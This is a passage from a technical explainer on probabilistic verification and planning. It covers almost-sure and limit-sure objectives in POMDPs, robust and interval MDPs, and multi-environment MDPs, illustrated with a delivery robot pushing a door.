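The two models still have the same winning regions, since the robot could ignore the coin and use the gate, but this particular policy does not carry over from one model to the other. The example is artificial, but a learning agent that keeps an exact count of everything it has seen also has unbounded memory, so the result about carrying policies over does not cover such an agent.

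### Probabilities that drift

*Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) gives polynomial-time algorithms for models that specify only an interval for each transition probability. The interval can mean either that the probability has one unknown value throughout the run or that its value may change at every visit to the state.

Suppose pushing is the only way out of the Corridor, and all we know is that each push succeeds with a probability strictly between zero and one. If this probability is constant, the robot almost surely gets out. But if the hinges rust, so that the i-th push succeeds with probability 1/2ⁱ, then every push fails with probability

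½ · ¾ · ⅞ · … ≈ 0.29.

The robot gets out with probability only about 0.71, even though each push has some chance of working. No other policy does better, so the winning region changes here as well.

This is why McIver and Morgan require probabilities to stay some fixed margin away from zero and one. In their example, a program has a counter n. In each step it stops with probability 1/n², and otherwise it raises n by one. Since 1 − 1/k² = (k−1)(k+1)/k², most factors cancel in the probability of never stopping:

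(1 − 1/n²)·(1 − 1/(n+1)²)·… = (n−1)/n.

The program therefore stops with probability 1/n, or one half if it starts at n = 2. If its probability of stopping at each step were a constant above zero, it would stop almost surely.

A fixed margin is sufficient but not always necessary. If the pushes are independent and the i-th succeeds with probability 1/(i+1), then the first n all fail with probability ½ · ⅔ · … · n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1). This tends to zero, so the robot almost surely gets out, even though the chance that a given push opens the door also tends to zero. By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, whether the robot almost surely gets out through independent pushes depends on whether their success probabilities have an infinite sum.

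The margin below one matters for goals that require infinitely many failures. If the door loosens so that the i-th push fails with probability 1/2ⁱ, then almost surely only finitely many pushes fail. With a constant p strictly between zero and one, infinitely many pushes would almost surely fail.

### An agent that cannot see its state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives signals that may not reveal the state, and its policy can use only those signals. A robot without sensors is the extreme case. It starts in the Corridor and cannot tell whether a push has worked. Pushing at the Dock does nothing. Returning from the Dock takes the robot back to the Corridor for another lap, but if it tries to return while still in the Corridor, it drives into the Pit.

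A plan for this robot is a list k₁, k₂, k₃, … of how many times to push on each lap. Lap i goes wrong with probability (1−p)^kᵢ, so the robot keeps delivering forever with probability

(1 − (1−p)^k₁) · (1 − (1−p)^k₂) · (1 − (1−p)^k₃) · … .

Such a product is positive exactly when the subtracted terms have a finite sum. One plan pushes once on each of the first two laps, twice on each of the next four, three times on each of the next eight, and so on. For this plan, the sum is finite if p > 1/2 and infinite otherwise. The plan works forever with probability 0.77 when p = 0.9, and with probability zero when p = 0.5.

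This robot is a version of a probabilistic Büchi automaton, which Baier and Größer (2005) introduced in *Recognizing omega-regular Languages with Probabilistic Automata*. The automaton reads an infinite word, and each letter, together with the current state, determines the probabilities of the next state. It accepts the word if there is a positive probability that it visits accepting states infinitely often. *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2009) explains that the word acts as a policy. The whole word is fixed in advance, so it cannot react to the automaton's current state. For our robot, the letters are "push" and "return".

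In *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata*, Baier, Bertrand and Größer use a two-state automaton of this kind to show that the set of accepted words can depend on the exact probabilities. They call this surprising, because a simple graph analysis answers the corresponding questions for finite Markov chains and MDPs. The set can also depend on the probabilities if acceptance requires probability one instead of positive probability.

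The sensorless robot can also win limit-surely but not almost surely, which is impossible in a finite MDP where the agent sees the state. If it pushes m+i times on lap i, its chance of ever failing is at most the sum of (1−p)^(m+i) over all i, which is arbitrarily small for large enough m. But every plan has a positive chance of failing at the first return.

So far, only the success of particular plans has depended on p. *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the best achievable probability also depends on the transition probabilities. In a robot version, a lift takes the sensorless robot from the Lobby to the left or right hallway, each with probability one half. When the robot waits in a hallway, it stays there with probability x if it is in the left one and y if it is in the right one, and otherwise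 returns to the Lobby. "Exit" leads from the left hallway to the correct address and from the right hallway to a wrong one, and does nothing in the Lobby.

If the robot is still in a hallway after n waits, the odds that it is in the left one are (x/y)ⁿ to one. With x = 0.9, y = 0.8 and 40 waits, that is a probability of 0.99. The robot has probably gone back to the Lobby by then, but it can repeat the routine as often as it likes. So if x > y, the robot can reach the correct address limit-surely. If x ≤ y, no plan succeeds with probability greater than one half.

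A small addition to this example makes almost-sure satisfaction depend on the probabilities. Suppose the robot ends each attempt by reporting a delivery, which takes it back to the Lobby. The report is an error if the robot was not at the correct address. The LTL goal is to make infinitely many reports but only finitely many errors. If x > y, the robot can keep the error probability of the i-th report below 1/2ⁱ, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma it almost surely makes only finitely many errors. If x ≤ y, each report is wrong with probability at least one half, so a robot that keeps reporting almost surely makes infinitely many errors. The models have the same supports for all x and y strictly between zero and one, but the robot can win almost surely only when x > y.

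The winning policy needs unbounded memory because its attempts must keep getting longer. A finite-memory policy that wins in one POMDP would still win in any other with the same possible transitions and signals, since it turns each of them into a finite chain whether or not the agent sees the state.

### Which questions have an algorithm

Baier and colleagues give an algorithm for reaching a target with probability one in a POMDP. It tracks the set of states the agent might be in, which depends only on which transitions are possible. So if a target can be reached with probability one in one model, it can also be reached with probability one in any model with the same support, even when the agent cannot see its state.

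This result extends to recurrence goals by adding a final state, which the run enters with probability one half after every visit to the target. A policy almost surely reaches the final state in the new model exactly when it almost surely visits the target infinitely often in the old one. For persistence goals, no algorithm can decide whether the agent has a policy that succeeds with probability one.

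Knowing only the supports doesn't make such questions easier. Fijalkow and colleagues consider automata without sensors whose positive probabilities are unspecified. They show that no algorithm can always distinguish automata whose target is limit-surely reachable for every choice of these probabilities from those whose target is limit-surely reachable for none. Their proof simulates a fair coin by tossing a coin of unknown bias twice and counting only the results in which the two tosses differ, because heads–tails and tails–heads are equally likely whatever the bias. Whether the target is limit-surely reachable for every choice, and whether it is for some choice, also remain undecidable when each probability is known to within a small error.

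Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, report that the almost-sure question for parity objectives becomes decidable in exponential time if the agent may use only finite memory. The same holds for revealing POMDPs, where every visit to a state has a positive chance of revealing that state to the agent. For example, if our robot had a sensor that showed its location on one step in a hundred, it could push until a reading showed the Dock and only then return. Asadi and colleagues also prove that in every revealing POMDP some policy attains the best possible probability, so almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide again.

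A robust POMDP has uncertain probabilities as well as hidden states. At each step, the environment picks the next-state distribution from an uncertainty set, the set of distributions considered possible for that state and action. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, assume that each uncertainty set is a polytope, so it has finitely many corners, and that the environment can choose separately for each state and action. They show that such a model is equivalent to a game in which an opponent responds to each of the agent's actions by picking a corner. The opponent can produce any distribution in the set by choosing among the corners at random. The translation works in both directions and takes polynomial time, so results about these games carry over to these robust POMDPs.

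The table shows the resulting complexity of deciding whether the agent can win with probability one. The column for known probabilities follows *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, and the others follow Latha and colleagues. "Exponential" means that an exponential-time algorithm exists but a polynomial-time one does not.

| Goal | Known probabilities, agent can't see the state | Robust, both see the state | Robust, only the environment sees the state | Robust, both see only part |
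|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | exponential | polynomial | exponential | exponential |
| Reachability | exponential | polynomial | exponential | open |
| Recurrence | exponential | polynomial | exponential | open |
| Persistence | undecidable | polynomial | undecidable | undecidable |
| Any parity objective | undecidable | in NP ∩ coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

"In NP ∩ coNP" means that a short certificate can prove either answer, yes or no. When the environment sees the state and the agent does not, making the probabilities uncertain does not change the entries. The undecidable cases arise because the agent cannot see the state.

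### Goals that require counting

Even in a finite chain with fixed probabilities, same-support models can differ on whether a goal has probability one if no finite automaton can check that goal. One example is the earlier goal that half of all pushes succeed in the long run. Another, for a robot that always pushes, is that at some point more pushes have failed than succeeded. Checking this goal requires a counter for the difference between successes and failures. The difference can grow without limit, so the product of the robot's finite chain with the counter is infinite. The difference changes in the same way as the number of waiting parcels, with p in place of u, so the goal has probability one if p ≤ 1/2 and probability 2/3 if p = 0.6.

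For some goals outside the omega-regular class, almost-sure satisfaction still depends only on the supports. One such goal is that the robot spend a positive share of its time at the Dock in the long run, which no finite automaton can check. In a finite chain, a run that enters a bottom component spends a positive share of its time in each of the component's states, so this goal has probability one exactly when GF Dock does. This equivalence again requires finite memory. If the robot could wait at the Depot and waited i steps before lap i, it would still make infinitely many deliveries, but its share of time at the Dock would tend to zero.

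## Planning when the allowed probabilities may include zero

Engineers who cannot agree on exact probabilities may still agree on a range. They can then use a robust MDP, which is like a robust POMDP except that the agent and the environment both see the state. P(s, a) denotes the uncertainty set of state s and action a. For our robot, the engineers might allow any p from 0.2 to 0.9 and any ε from 0 to 0.01. The range for ε includes zero, so the allowed models do not all have the same support.

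After the agent picks an action, the environment picks a distribution from P(s, a), possibly a different one on every visit. Because the environment chooses separately for each state and action, it can combine a jammed door with risky rushing even if no engineer believes both are true. The agent wins almost surely if it has a policy that succeeds with probability one whatever the environment does.

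This environment is weaker than the opponent in the planning games that Ding and colleagues describe, because that opponent could make every push fail. If p must be at least 0.2, the environment can make pushes fail often, but a robot that keeps pushing will almost surely get through the door eventually.

### Sets that leave the supports unchanged

Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2011), in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications*, look for a policy that maximises the worst-case probability of satisfying an LTL formula. They assume that a transition with positive probability under one allowed distribution has positive probability under all of them, so all the allowed models are same-support models. For the robot, this assumption permits ε in [0.001, 0.01] but not ε in [0, 0.01].

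Under this assumption, the graph part of planning does not depend on the environment. A program can build the product with the automaton and find the winning end components once, because they are the same in every allowed model. It then only has to maximise the worst-case probability of reaching one of them. To do this, it keeps an estimate V(s) for each state and repeatedly replaces it by

max over a of ( min over δ in P(s, a) of the sum of δ(t)·V(t) over all t ).

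Wolff and colleagues first convert the product into an equivalent form for which shortest-path theory guarantees that such a calculation works. Finding a policy within κ of the best takes O(log 1/κ) times as long as with known probabilities.

If the uncertainty sets are also closed, each possible transition has a smallest allowed probability, which is positive by the assumption. The argument with blocks of steps then works as it did for the door that sticks more on damp days, so a finite-memory policy that wins almost surely in one allowed model wins almost surely against every environment.

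### Reliable progress and possible danger

When the allowed probabilities may include zero, the agent may have to guard against a transition that it cannot rely on. In *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption about supports and require only that the uncertainty sets be closed. Their algorithms use two yes-or-no tests, which they call oracles. Below, δ(X) is the total probability that δ gives to a set of states X.

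- The agent can force a chance of entering X from s if some action a has δ(X) > 0 for every δ in P(s, a).
- The environment can force a chance of entering X from s if every action a has δ(X) > 0 for some δ in P(s, a).

For the robot in the Corridor, the tests depend on the following outcomes:

| Action | Possible under every allowed distribution | Possible under at least one |
|---|---|---|
| push, p in [0.2, 0.9] | Dock, Corridor | Dock, Corridor |
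| push, p in [0, 0.9] | Corridor | Dock, Corridor |
| rush, ε in [0, 0.01] | Dock | Dock, Pit |

To make progress, a plan may rely only on outcomes that are possible under every allowed distribution, but it must account for any danger that is possible under at least one of them. If all the allowed distributions have the same support, the outcomes possible under every distribution are the same as those possible under at least one.

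The rule for progress applies to sets of states, and checking one transition at a time can be too pessimistic. Suppose a successful push leads to the left or the right loading bay, and the environment may split the probability of success between them in any way, including giving all of it to one bay. The robot is then not guaranteed a chance of reaching any particular bay, but it is guaranteed a chance of reaching one of the two, which is enough if it can unload in either.

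Repeating a test gives a positive attractor. The agent's positive attractor of a target T starts with T and keeps adding states from which the agent can guarantee a positive probability of entering the set built so far. The resulting set contains exactly the states from which the agent has a policy that reaches T with positive probability against every environment. The environment's positive attractor is built the same way, using the other test.

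The algorithm for reaching T with probability one alternates between the two attractors. We can assume that a run stays in T once it gets there, since this doesn't affect whether it reaches T.

```
INPUT    uncertainty sets P(s, a); target set T

Repeat:
   1. R := T
      add to R every state from which the agent can force
         a chance of entering R, until nothing changes
      B := all remaining states outside R
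   2. Z := B
      add to Z every state from which the environment can force
         a chance of entering Z, until nothing changes
   3. delete the states in Z, and every action that may lead
         to Z under at least one allowed distribution
until B is empty

OUTPUT   the states that are left
```

With p in [0.2, 0.9], ε in [0, 0.01] and the Dock as target, R grows in the first pass from the Dock to the Corridor and then to the Depot, so B contains only the Pit. The environment cannot force the robot into the Pit, because a push never leads there, so Z also contains only the Pit. Step 3 deletes the Pit and "rush". In the second pass, the robot can still rely on "push", so B is empty and the algorithm stops. The robot can reach the Dock with probability one from everywhere except the Pit. It always returns from the Dock to the Depot, so "always push" also satisfies GF Dock.

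Now let p range over [0, 0.9]. The first pass has the same result, although the Corridor now enters R only through "rush", which leads to the Dock with probability at least 0.99. Step 3 again deletes "rush", because it may also lead to the Pit. In the second pass, "push" is the only action left in the Corridor, and the environment can set p to zero. B therefore contains the Corridor and the Depot, and the algorithm deletes both. The robot can no longer guarantee even one delivery with probability one. If the engineers knew that ε was exactly zero, the algorithm would keep "rush" and the robot would win again.

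The block argument explains why the remaining states are winning. Because there are finitely many states and sets, and the uncertainty sets are closed, every positive probability that the agent can guarantee is at least some q > 0. With n states, the agent reaches the target within n steps with probability at least qⁿ, whatever the environment does and whichever remaining state the run has reached. The resulting policy is deterministic and memoryless.

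From a state in B, the environment can keep the run away from the target as long as the agent uses the remaining actions. If the agent uses a deleted action, the environment can respond with a distribution that may lead to a deleted state. Either way, the environment can force a probability of failure that has a positive lower bound, because there are only finitely many states and actions. So the agent can't win limit-surely from a deleted state either.

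Asadi and colleagues prove that almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide for every parity objective on these models. The two differ in the snowball fight because both players choose at the same time, so the hidden player can run at a moment the opponent cannot foresee. Here the environment sees the robot's action before it responds. If the door may be jammed, the robot must rush to leave the Corridor, and the environment can make that rush fail with probability 0.01 however long the robot waits.

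### Carrying out the tests

Each pass except the last deletes at least one state, so with n states the loop needs at most about n³ tests. The difficulty of each test depends on the shape of the uncertainty sets. If linear inequalities describe a set, as they do for intervals, both tests reduce to linear programming. An action fails the agent's test if the inequalities have a solution with δ(X) = 0, and it passes the environment's test if they have one with δ(X) > 0.

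Statisticians often allow every distribution within some distance R of an estimate. Suppose the engineers estimate p at 0.3 and use Euclidean distance. To jam the door, the environment must move 0.3 of the probability from the Dock to the Corridor, a distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. Pushing is therefore reliable if R is below this distance. If there are more possible outcomes outside the target, the environment can move the distribution the shortest distance by spreading the probability equally among them.

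This calculation assumes that the environment cannot make new outcomes possible. Without that restriction, even a tiny R would let a push or any other action end in the Pit, and the robot could not guarantee any safety goal that forbids a location. Asadi and colleagues note that other papers also consider sets in which the support of the estimate cannot grow. As with smoothing, this restriction requires someone to decide first which transitions are possible.

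Asadi and colleagues tested their algorithm on slippery grids with up to 80 × 80 cells and standard verification models with up to 10,000 states. They built sets around the transition probabilities using three distances: L1, which adds up the changes in individual probabilities; L2, the Euclidean distance; and L∞, which takes the largest change. With a limit of 60 seconds per instance, the algorithm solved 426 of 432 reachability instances, while an existing method solved 81.

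The existing method cannot handle the 144 instances with L2 sets, because it needs sets with finitely many corners. Of the other 288 instances, the new algorithm solved 283 and the existing method solved 81. On instances that both solved, the new algorithm took about 0.1 seconds and the existing method took more than six seconds. But the existing method is designed to compute long-run average rewards, so it does more numerical work than checking whether the probability is one requires.

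It also turns the model into a game in which the environment picks a corner of the uncertainty set. Suppose an action has 20 equally likely outcomes, and each probability may change by up to 0.01. At a corner, ten probabilities rise by 0.01 and ten fall by 0.01, so there are 184,756 corners. Latha and colleagues solve reachability in time linear in the size of the model, but they assume that the input lists all the corners, which the two tests don't require.

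### From reachability to parity

For a parity objective, the algorithm calls itself on smaller models. It works on the product with the automaton. Let d be the largest number of any state, and suppose that d is even. (If it is odd, we can use d+1 instead, even though no state has that number.)

1. Let B be the set of states from which the agent cannot force a chance of reaching a state with number d.
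2. Restrict the model to B, and allow the environment only distributions that stay in B. Call the algorithm with the players' roles swapped to find the set W of states from which the environment can make the agent fail with probability one.
3. Delete W, all states from which the environment can force a chance of reaching W, and all actions that may lead to these states.
4. Repeat until W is empty. The agent wins from the states that are left.

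Outside B, the agent can always ensure a positive chance of reaching number d. If the run keeps leaving B, it almost surely meets d infinitely often, and the agent wins because d is even. If the run stays in B from some point on, the agent can follow a policy that succeeds there with probability above some positive bound from every state. Asadi and colleagues use a zero-one law to show that such a policy succeeds with probability one. As a run goes on, the probability of success given what has happened so far almost surely tends to zero or one. Under this policy it stays above a positive bound, so it almost surely tends to one.

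For GF Dock, d = 2 and only the Dock has that number. With p in [0, 0.9] and ε in [0, 0.01], the first round deletes the Pit and "rush". In the second round, the environment can keep the robot in the Corridor, so W consists of the Corridor and the Depot. The Dock is deleted too, because "return" leads to the Depot. So the robot cannot win GF Dock almost surely from any state.

The algorithm needs about n^(d+2) tests, which is polynomial for any fixed d, including for recurrence and persistence goals. A refined version needs only n^O(log d). On 135 grids where the agent had to alternate forever between supplies on the left and right edges, the simple version solved all of them and the refined version solved 120. The refined version's extra bookkeeping evidently didn't help at the small values of d on these grids.

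### Intervals with open ends

Sproston studies interval Markov chains, which have no agent and whose intervals may have open ends. Engineers who are certain that the door can open but don't know how often would write p in (0, 0.9], which excludes zero, instead of [0, 0.9].

Which supports are possible depends on all the intervals at a state together. A set of outgoing edges can be the support of an allowed distribution if it meets two conditions:

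- Every edge outside the set has an interval that contains zero, so the environment can switch it off.
- The upper ends of the intervals inside the set add up to more than one, or to exactly one with all these upper ends included.

The second condition ensures that the edges in the set can carry all the probability. (There is one exception. If the lower ends of all the intervals already add up to one, every probability must equal its lower end, so only edges with positive lower ends are possible.)

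If a push has p in [0, 0.9], the edge back to the Corridor has a probability in [0.1, 1], and the possible supports are {Corridor} and {Dock, Corridor}. If p is in (0, 0.9], the environment cannot set the probability of reaching the Dock to zero, so the only possible support is {Dock, Corridor}.

Even if a transition's interval contains zero, its probability may have to be positive, because the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the left hallway with a probability in [0, 0.6], to the right hallway with a probability in [0, 0.6], and back to the Lobby with a probability in [0, 0.3]. The right hallway and the Lobby have a combined probability of at most 0.9, so the left hallway always has a probability of at least 0.1. The same is true of the right hallway. A planner who only checked whether each interval contains zero would wrongly conclude that either hallway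 could have probability zero.

A state with k outgoing edges can have up to 2ᵏ − 1 possible supports, and it has that many when every interval is [0, 1]. Sproston's algorithms do not list them. To decide whether the next state can be kept inside a set X, they check that the environment can assign probability zero to every edge that leaves X, and that the upper ends of the remaining intervals have a large enough sum. This takes a sum and a comparison for each state.

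A robot that can only push gets out of the Corridor with the following worst-case probabilities, depending on whether p is fixed once or the environment picks it again at each push:

| Allowed p | Fixed once | Picked again at each push |
|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.9] | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0.9] | 1 | as close to 0 as the environment likes |
| [0, 0.9] | 0 | 0 |

The middle row applies only when the range of allowed probabilities excludes zero but comes arbitrarily close to it, and the environment can choose p again for each push. As in the example of the rusting hinges, the environment can then lower p so quickly that the total chance of success is tiny. It can't make that chance zero, because even the first push might work.

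The tests of Asadi and colleagues would give the wrong answer for this row if we applied them to the open interval. The agent would pass its test because every allowed p is positive. But the block argument needs a common positive lower bound q, and the open interval has none, so the algorithm needs closed sets.

Sproston handles the row with a variant of end components, strongly connected sets of states that the run can leave only with a probability that the environment can make arbitrarily small. Every edge leaving such a set must have a lower endpoint of zero, and at each state the upper endpoints of the edges inside must add up to at least one. The Corridor by itself is such a set. A run reaches its target with probability one against every environment exactly when every such set it can reach contains a target state. These conditions don't depend on whether the intervals include their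 endpoints, so for this question (0, 0.9] is as bad as [0, 0.9] when the environment can keep changing p.

We can ask whether a target is reached with probability zero or one, and whether this holds for some or for all allowed choices. In the longer 2023 version of the paper, Sproston shows that for three of these four questions, the answer is the same whether the probabilities are fixed or picked again. The answer can differ only for "probability one for all choices", and only if the environment has unbounded memory. With finite memory, it can use only finitely many values of p, and the smallest of them is positive.

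### Transitions to sets of states

People sometimes know the probability that an action works but not exactly where it will lead. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, model a robot that drives between hexagonal cells. In one cell, driving forward works with probability 0.8 and takes the robot to one of two neighbouring cells, depending on its precise position, which the sensors do not show. The robot drifts into each of two other cells with probability 0.1. The model assigns the 0.8 to the pair of neighbouring cells, and the environment determines how it is divided between them.

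These set-valued transitions are a special case of a robust MDP, so the rule about progress and danger applies in a simple form. An action makes reliable progress towards X if at least one of its positive-probability sets lies entirely inside X. It is dangerous for X if at least one of these sets contains a state of X.

The ordinary method with end components would draw an edge to each of the two neighbouring cells. This could lead to the conclusion that the robot will visit both infinitely often, but the environment can always send it to the same one. Yu and colleagues therefore compute the winning region directly. Their algorithm checks each accepting state of the product to see whether the robot can reach an accepting state again from there with worst-case probability one. It deletes the states that fail and repeats the check until none do. The robot then has to maximize its worst-case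 probability of reaching the winning region.

In a test with 10 × 5 cells, the robot had to keep visiting three kinds of base station and never hit an obstacle. The product had 800 states, 509 of them in the winning region, and the guaranteed probability of success from the initial state was 0.85. Yu and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each, with randomly chosen divisions of the set-valued transitions, and 868 succeeded. This is consistent with the guarantee but is only a weak test of it, because a random environment is less adverse than the worst one, and a 2,000-step run can't show that a robot visits a station infinitely often.

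The algorithm calculates the probabilities by repeated updates and stops when they change by less than 0.001, so it cannot reliably distinguish a probability of exactly 1 from a probability slightly below 1. The attractor method could determine exactly whether the probability is 1, because set-valued transitions give closed uncertainty sets.

### Exact worst-case probabilities

When no policy guarantees success with probability one, the agent may still guarantee a high probability. With p in [0, 0.9] and ε in [0, 0.01], a robot that rushes makes at least one delivery with probability 0.99 or more. For GF Dock, the highest probability it can guarantee is zero, because the environment can jam the door and make every rush risky.

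*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) computes such guarantees exactly for all parity objectives when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty sets. It first solves the case of a fixed memoryless policy, where only the environment has choices. The environment tries to reach an end component in which it can make the largest recurring number odd. A linear program that treats the run as a flow finds the worst-case probability of avoiding all such components.

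Suppose that in each step a robot moves from the Corridor to the Dock with a probability in [0.1, 0.3] and to the Pit with a probability in [0.01, 0.02]. Otherwise it stays put. Once in the Dock, it parks there for good. Let x be the expected number of steps that start in the Corridor, and let f and g be the probabilities that the robot eventually moves to the Dock and to the Pit. The constraints are

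f + g = 1,  0.1x ≤ f ≤ 0.3x,  0.01x ≤ g ≤ 0.02x.

The smallest possible f is 0.83, when x = 8.3. The environment achieves this by always choosing 0.1 for the Dock and 0.02 for the Pit. The step probabilities are f/x and g/x, and multiplying their limits by x keeps all the constraints linear.

To find the best policy, the algorithm starts with any deterministic memoryless policy and repeatedly improves it. It calculates each state's value, which is the worst-case probability of success from that state, then switches to any action whose worst-case value after one step is higher. This alone can get stuck. Suppose p is in [0.2, 0.9], the robot can also wait at the Depot, and the goal is GF Dock. The first policy waits at the Depot forever, pushes in the Corridor and returns from the Dock. It fails from every state, so every state has value zero, and going to the Corridor looks no better than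 waiting.

The algorithm then groups states with the same value and runs the almost-sure procedure inside each group, using only actions that don't change the worst-case value. In the example, this finds the policy that goes to the Corridor and pushes, which raises the value from zero to one everywhere except in the Pit. If neither kind of improvement is possible, the policy is optimal.

The algorithm may need exponentially many improvements in theory, but it needs few in practice and uses only polynomial space. Asadi and colleagues compared it with a program that lists the corners of the uncertainty sets and solves the resulting game. When the number of possible next states grew with the model, the new algorithm handled models about ten times as large within two minutes. On grids where each action had at most three outcomes, there were few corners, and the other program was about ten times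 faster.

Asadi and colleagues also prove that both players have optimal deterministic memoryless policies. An optimal policy of this kind for the environment always picks the same distribution for a given state and action, so it amounts to a single ordinary MDP from the allowed set. An environment that can change the probabilities at every step therefore does no more harm than the worst fixed model. For the robot with p in [0, 0.9] and ε in [0, 0.01], one worst model has p = 0 and ε = 0.01. If the engineers know that the door and the floor are never both bad, this model is not a candidate, and the guarantee is too pessimistic.

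## Planning for one of several fixed models that disagree about what is possible

Suppose the engineers know that the door and the floor are never both bad. In the jammed-door model, p = 0 and ε = 0, so pushing never works and rushing is safe. In the slippery-floor model, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.01.

If one of the two models is true throughout, the robot can do much better than against an environment that may combine the jammed door with the slippery floor. It first pushes the door up to 20 times. A push can succeed only in the slippery-floor model, so one success shows that the door works, and the robot keeps pushing on every lap. If all 20 pushes fail, it rushes from then on. This policy always works if the door is jammed. If the floor is slippery, it fails with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million.

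Raskin and Sankur introduced this kind of problem under the name multi-environment MDP. A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions, whose transition probabilities and supports may differ. One of them is the true model throughout. The agent sees the state but not which model is true, and it needs a single policy that achieves the goal in every model. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, give the examples of guessing a fixed password and steering a robot around a stationary obstacle whose position is unknown.

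### Two doors

In this version of the example, the robot chooses between a left and a right door at the end of the Corridor instead of between "push" and "rush". In the model Left, only the left door leads to the Dock, and in Right, only the right door does. What the robot can achieve depends on what happens when it chooses the wrong door.

Suppose first that the wrong door is locked, so trying it only wastes a step. The correct door sticks and opens with probability 0.5 on each try. The robot can alternate between the doors until one opens, which takes at most four tries on average, and then use that door on every lap. This satisfies GF Dock with probability one in both models. Tossing a coin to choose the door each time also works, but always trying the same door fails in one of the models.

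An environment that could switch between Left and Right at every step would prevent all deliveries by locking whichever door the robot tries. The robot could learn nothing useful from its past, because a door that opened at one step might be locked at the next. When the model is fixed, a single trip through the left door rules out Right for good. Raskin and Sankur point out that earlier work on uncertain MDPs assumed an independent choice in each round, which makes the guarantees too pessimistic because it ignores what the agent can learn from the run.

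Fixing the choice doesn't help if the environment can still choose separately for each door, because it can then lock both permanently. The robot wins in the locked-door example because no model in the list has both doors locked.

Now suppose that the correct door always opens, but the wrong one leads to the Pit. Each model has a winning policy, but no policy wins in both. If the robot first chooses the left door with probability x, it succeeds with probability at most x in Left and at most 1−x in Right, so in at least one model its probability of success is at most one half. The robot learns which model is true when it goes through a door, but if it chose wrongly, it can no longer use this knowledge.

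Finally, suppose the robot can listen at the doors before it chooses. Listening is harmless and returns "left" with probability 0.6 in Left and 0.4 in Right, independently each time, and "right" otherwise. The robot listens 500 times and opens the door it heard more often.

In Left, the expected number of "left" answers is 300, so the vote can go wrong only if the number falls short of this by at least 50. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that n independent yes-or-no trials fall short of their expected total by at least t:

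Pr(shortfall ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2t²/n).

With n = 500 and t = 50, the bound is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The same bound holds in Right. The exact probability is about four in a million if we count ties as errors. Once the robot reaches the Dock, it knows the model for certain, so it only has to listen on the first lap.

The robot can make the probability of error as small as we like by listening longer, so it can achieve GF Dock limit-surely. But it can't achieve it almost surely. Every finite sequence of answers has positive probability in both models. If a policy opens the left door after some sequence, it has a positive chance in Right of getting the same answers, opening that door and ending in the Pit. The same argument applies to the right door, and a robot that never opens a door makes no deliveries.

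| Wrong door | Can the robot listen? | Almost surely? | Limit-surely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | no | yes | yes |
| leads to the Pit | no | no | no |
| leads to the Pit | yes | no | yes |

### What observations can rule out

If the robot starts with even odds, each "left" multiplies the odds in favour of Left by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "right" divides them by 1.5. After 300 "left" and 200 "right" answers, the odds are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. They never become infinite, because both answers are possible in both models. The robot can therefore distinguish models that differ only in positive probabilities, but a small chance of error always remains.

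A difference in supports can rule out a model with certainty, but only if a transition occurs that the model says is impossible. A successful push rules out the jammed-door model, but 20 failed pushes don't rule out the slippery-floor model, because a door that works half the time can fail 20 times in a row. Not seeing a transition is therefore only probabilistic evidence, like listening.

Raskin and Sankur give a bound on the number of samples. If a transition has probabilities d₁ and d₂ in two models, the agent can identify the model with error at most κ after

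2 ln(1/κ) / (d₁ − d₂)²

samples. For the robot, this is 2 × 10 / 0.2² = 500. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the bound would be 50,000. The agent must be able to collect these samples without spoiling its chances, as the robot can by listening.

### Solving the smallest sets first

An algorithm for almost-sure goals tracks the set J of models that are still possible, and it can ignore evidence that makes a model unlikely without ruling it out. After each transition, it removes from J every model in which that transition has probability zero. J never grows, because a removed model can't become possible again.

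*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* proves that the agent needs no other memory. If any policy wins almost surely in all the models, so does one that picks its actions, possibly at random, from the current state and J alone. (As before, the state includes the automaton's progress if the goal requires it.)

Chatterjee and colleagues give a short recursive algorithm in their 2025 paper on multiple environments. They call a transition revealing if it is possible in some models of J but not all. The algorithm first works out whether the agent could still win after each revealing transition, when fewer models remain.

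```
WIN(J)     J is a set of models, any of which may be true

1. For each revealing transition from s to t:
      K := the models of J in which it is possible
      redirect it to "won" if t is in WIN(K), else to "lost"

2. Repeat until nothing changes:
      P := the states that are winning in every model of J
           when we take each model by itself
      delete every state from which the agent cannot be certain
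         to stay in P, whichever model of J is true
      delete every action that may lead to a deleted state
         in at least one model of J

OUTPUT   the states that are left
```

"Won" and "lost" are extra states that the run never leaves. If J contains a single model, there are no revealing transitions, and step 2 finds the ordinary winning region. The program can therefore solve the single models first, then the pairs, and so on up to the full list.

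When the wrong door is locked, going through the left door to the Dock is possible only in Left. The Dock is winning in Left, so step 1 redirects this transition to "won" and does the same for the right door. Each model by itself then has a policy that reaches "won" from the Corridor, and trying the other model's door does no harm. Step 2 deletes none of the three places on the delivery loop.

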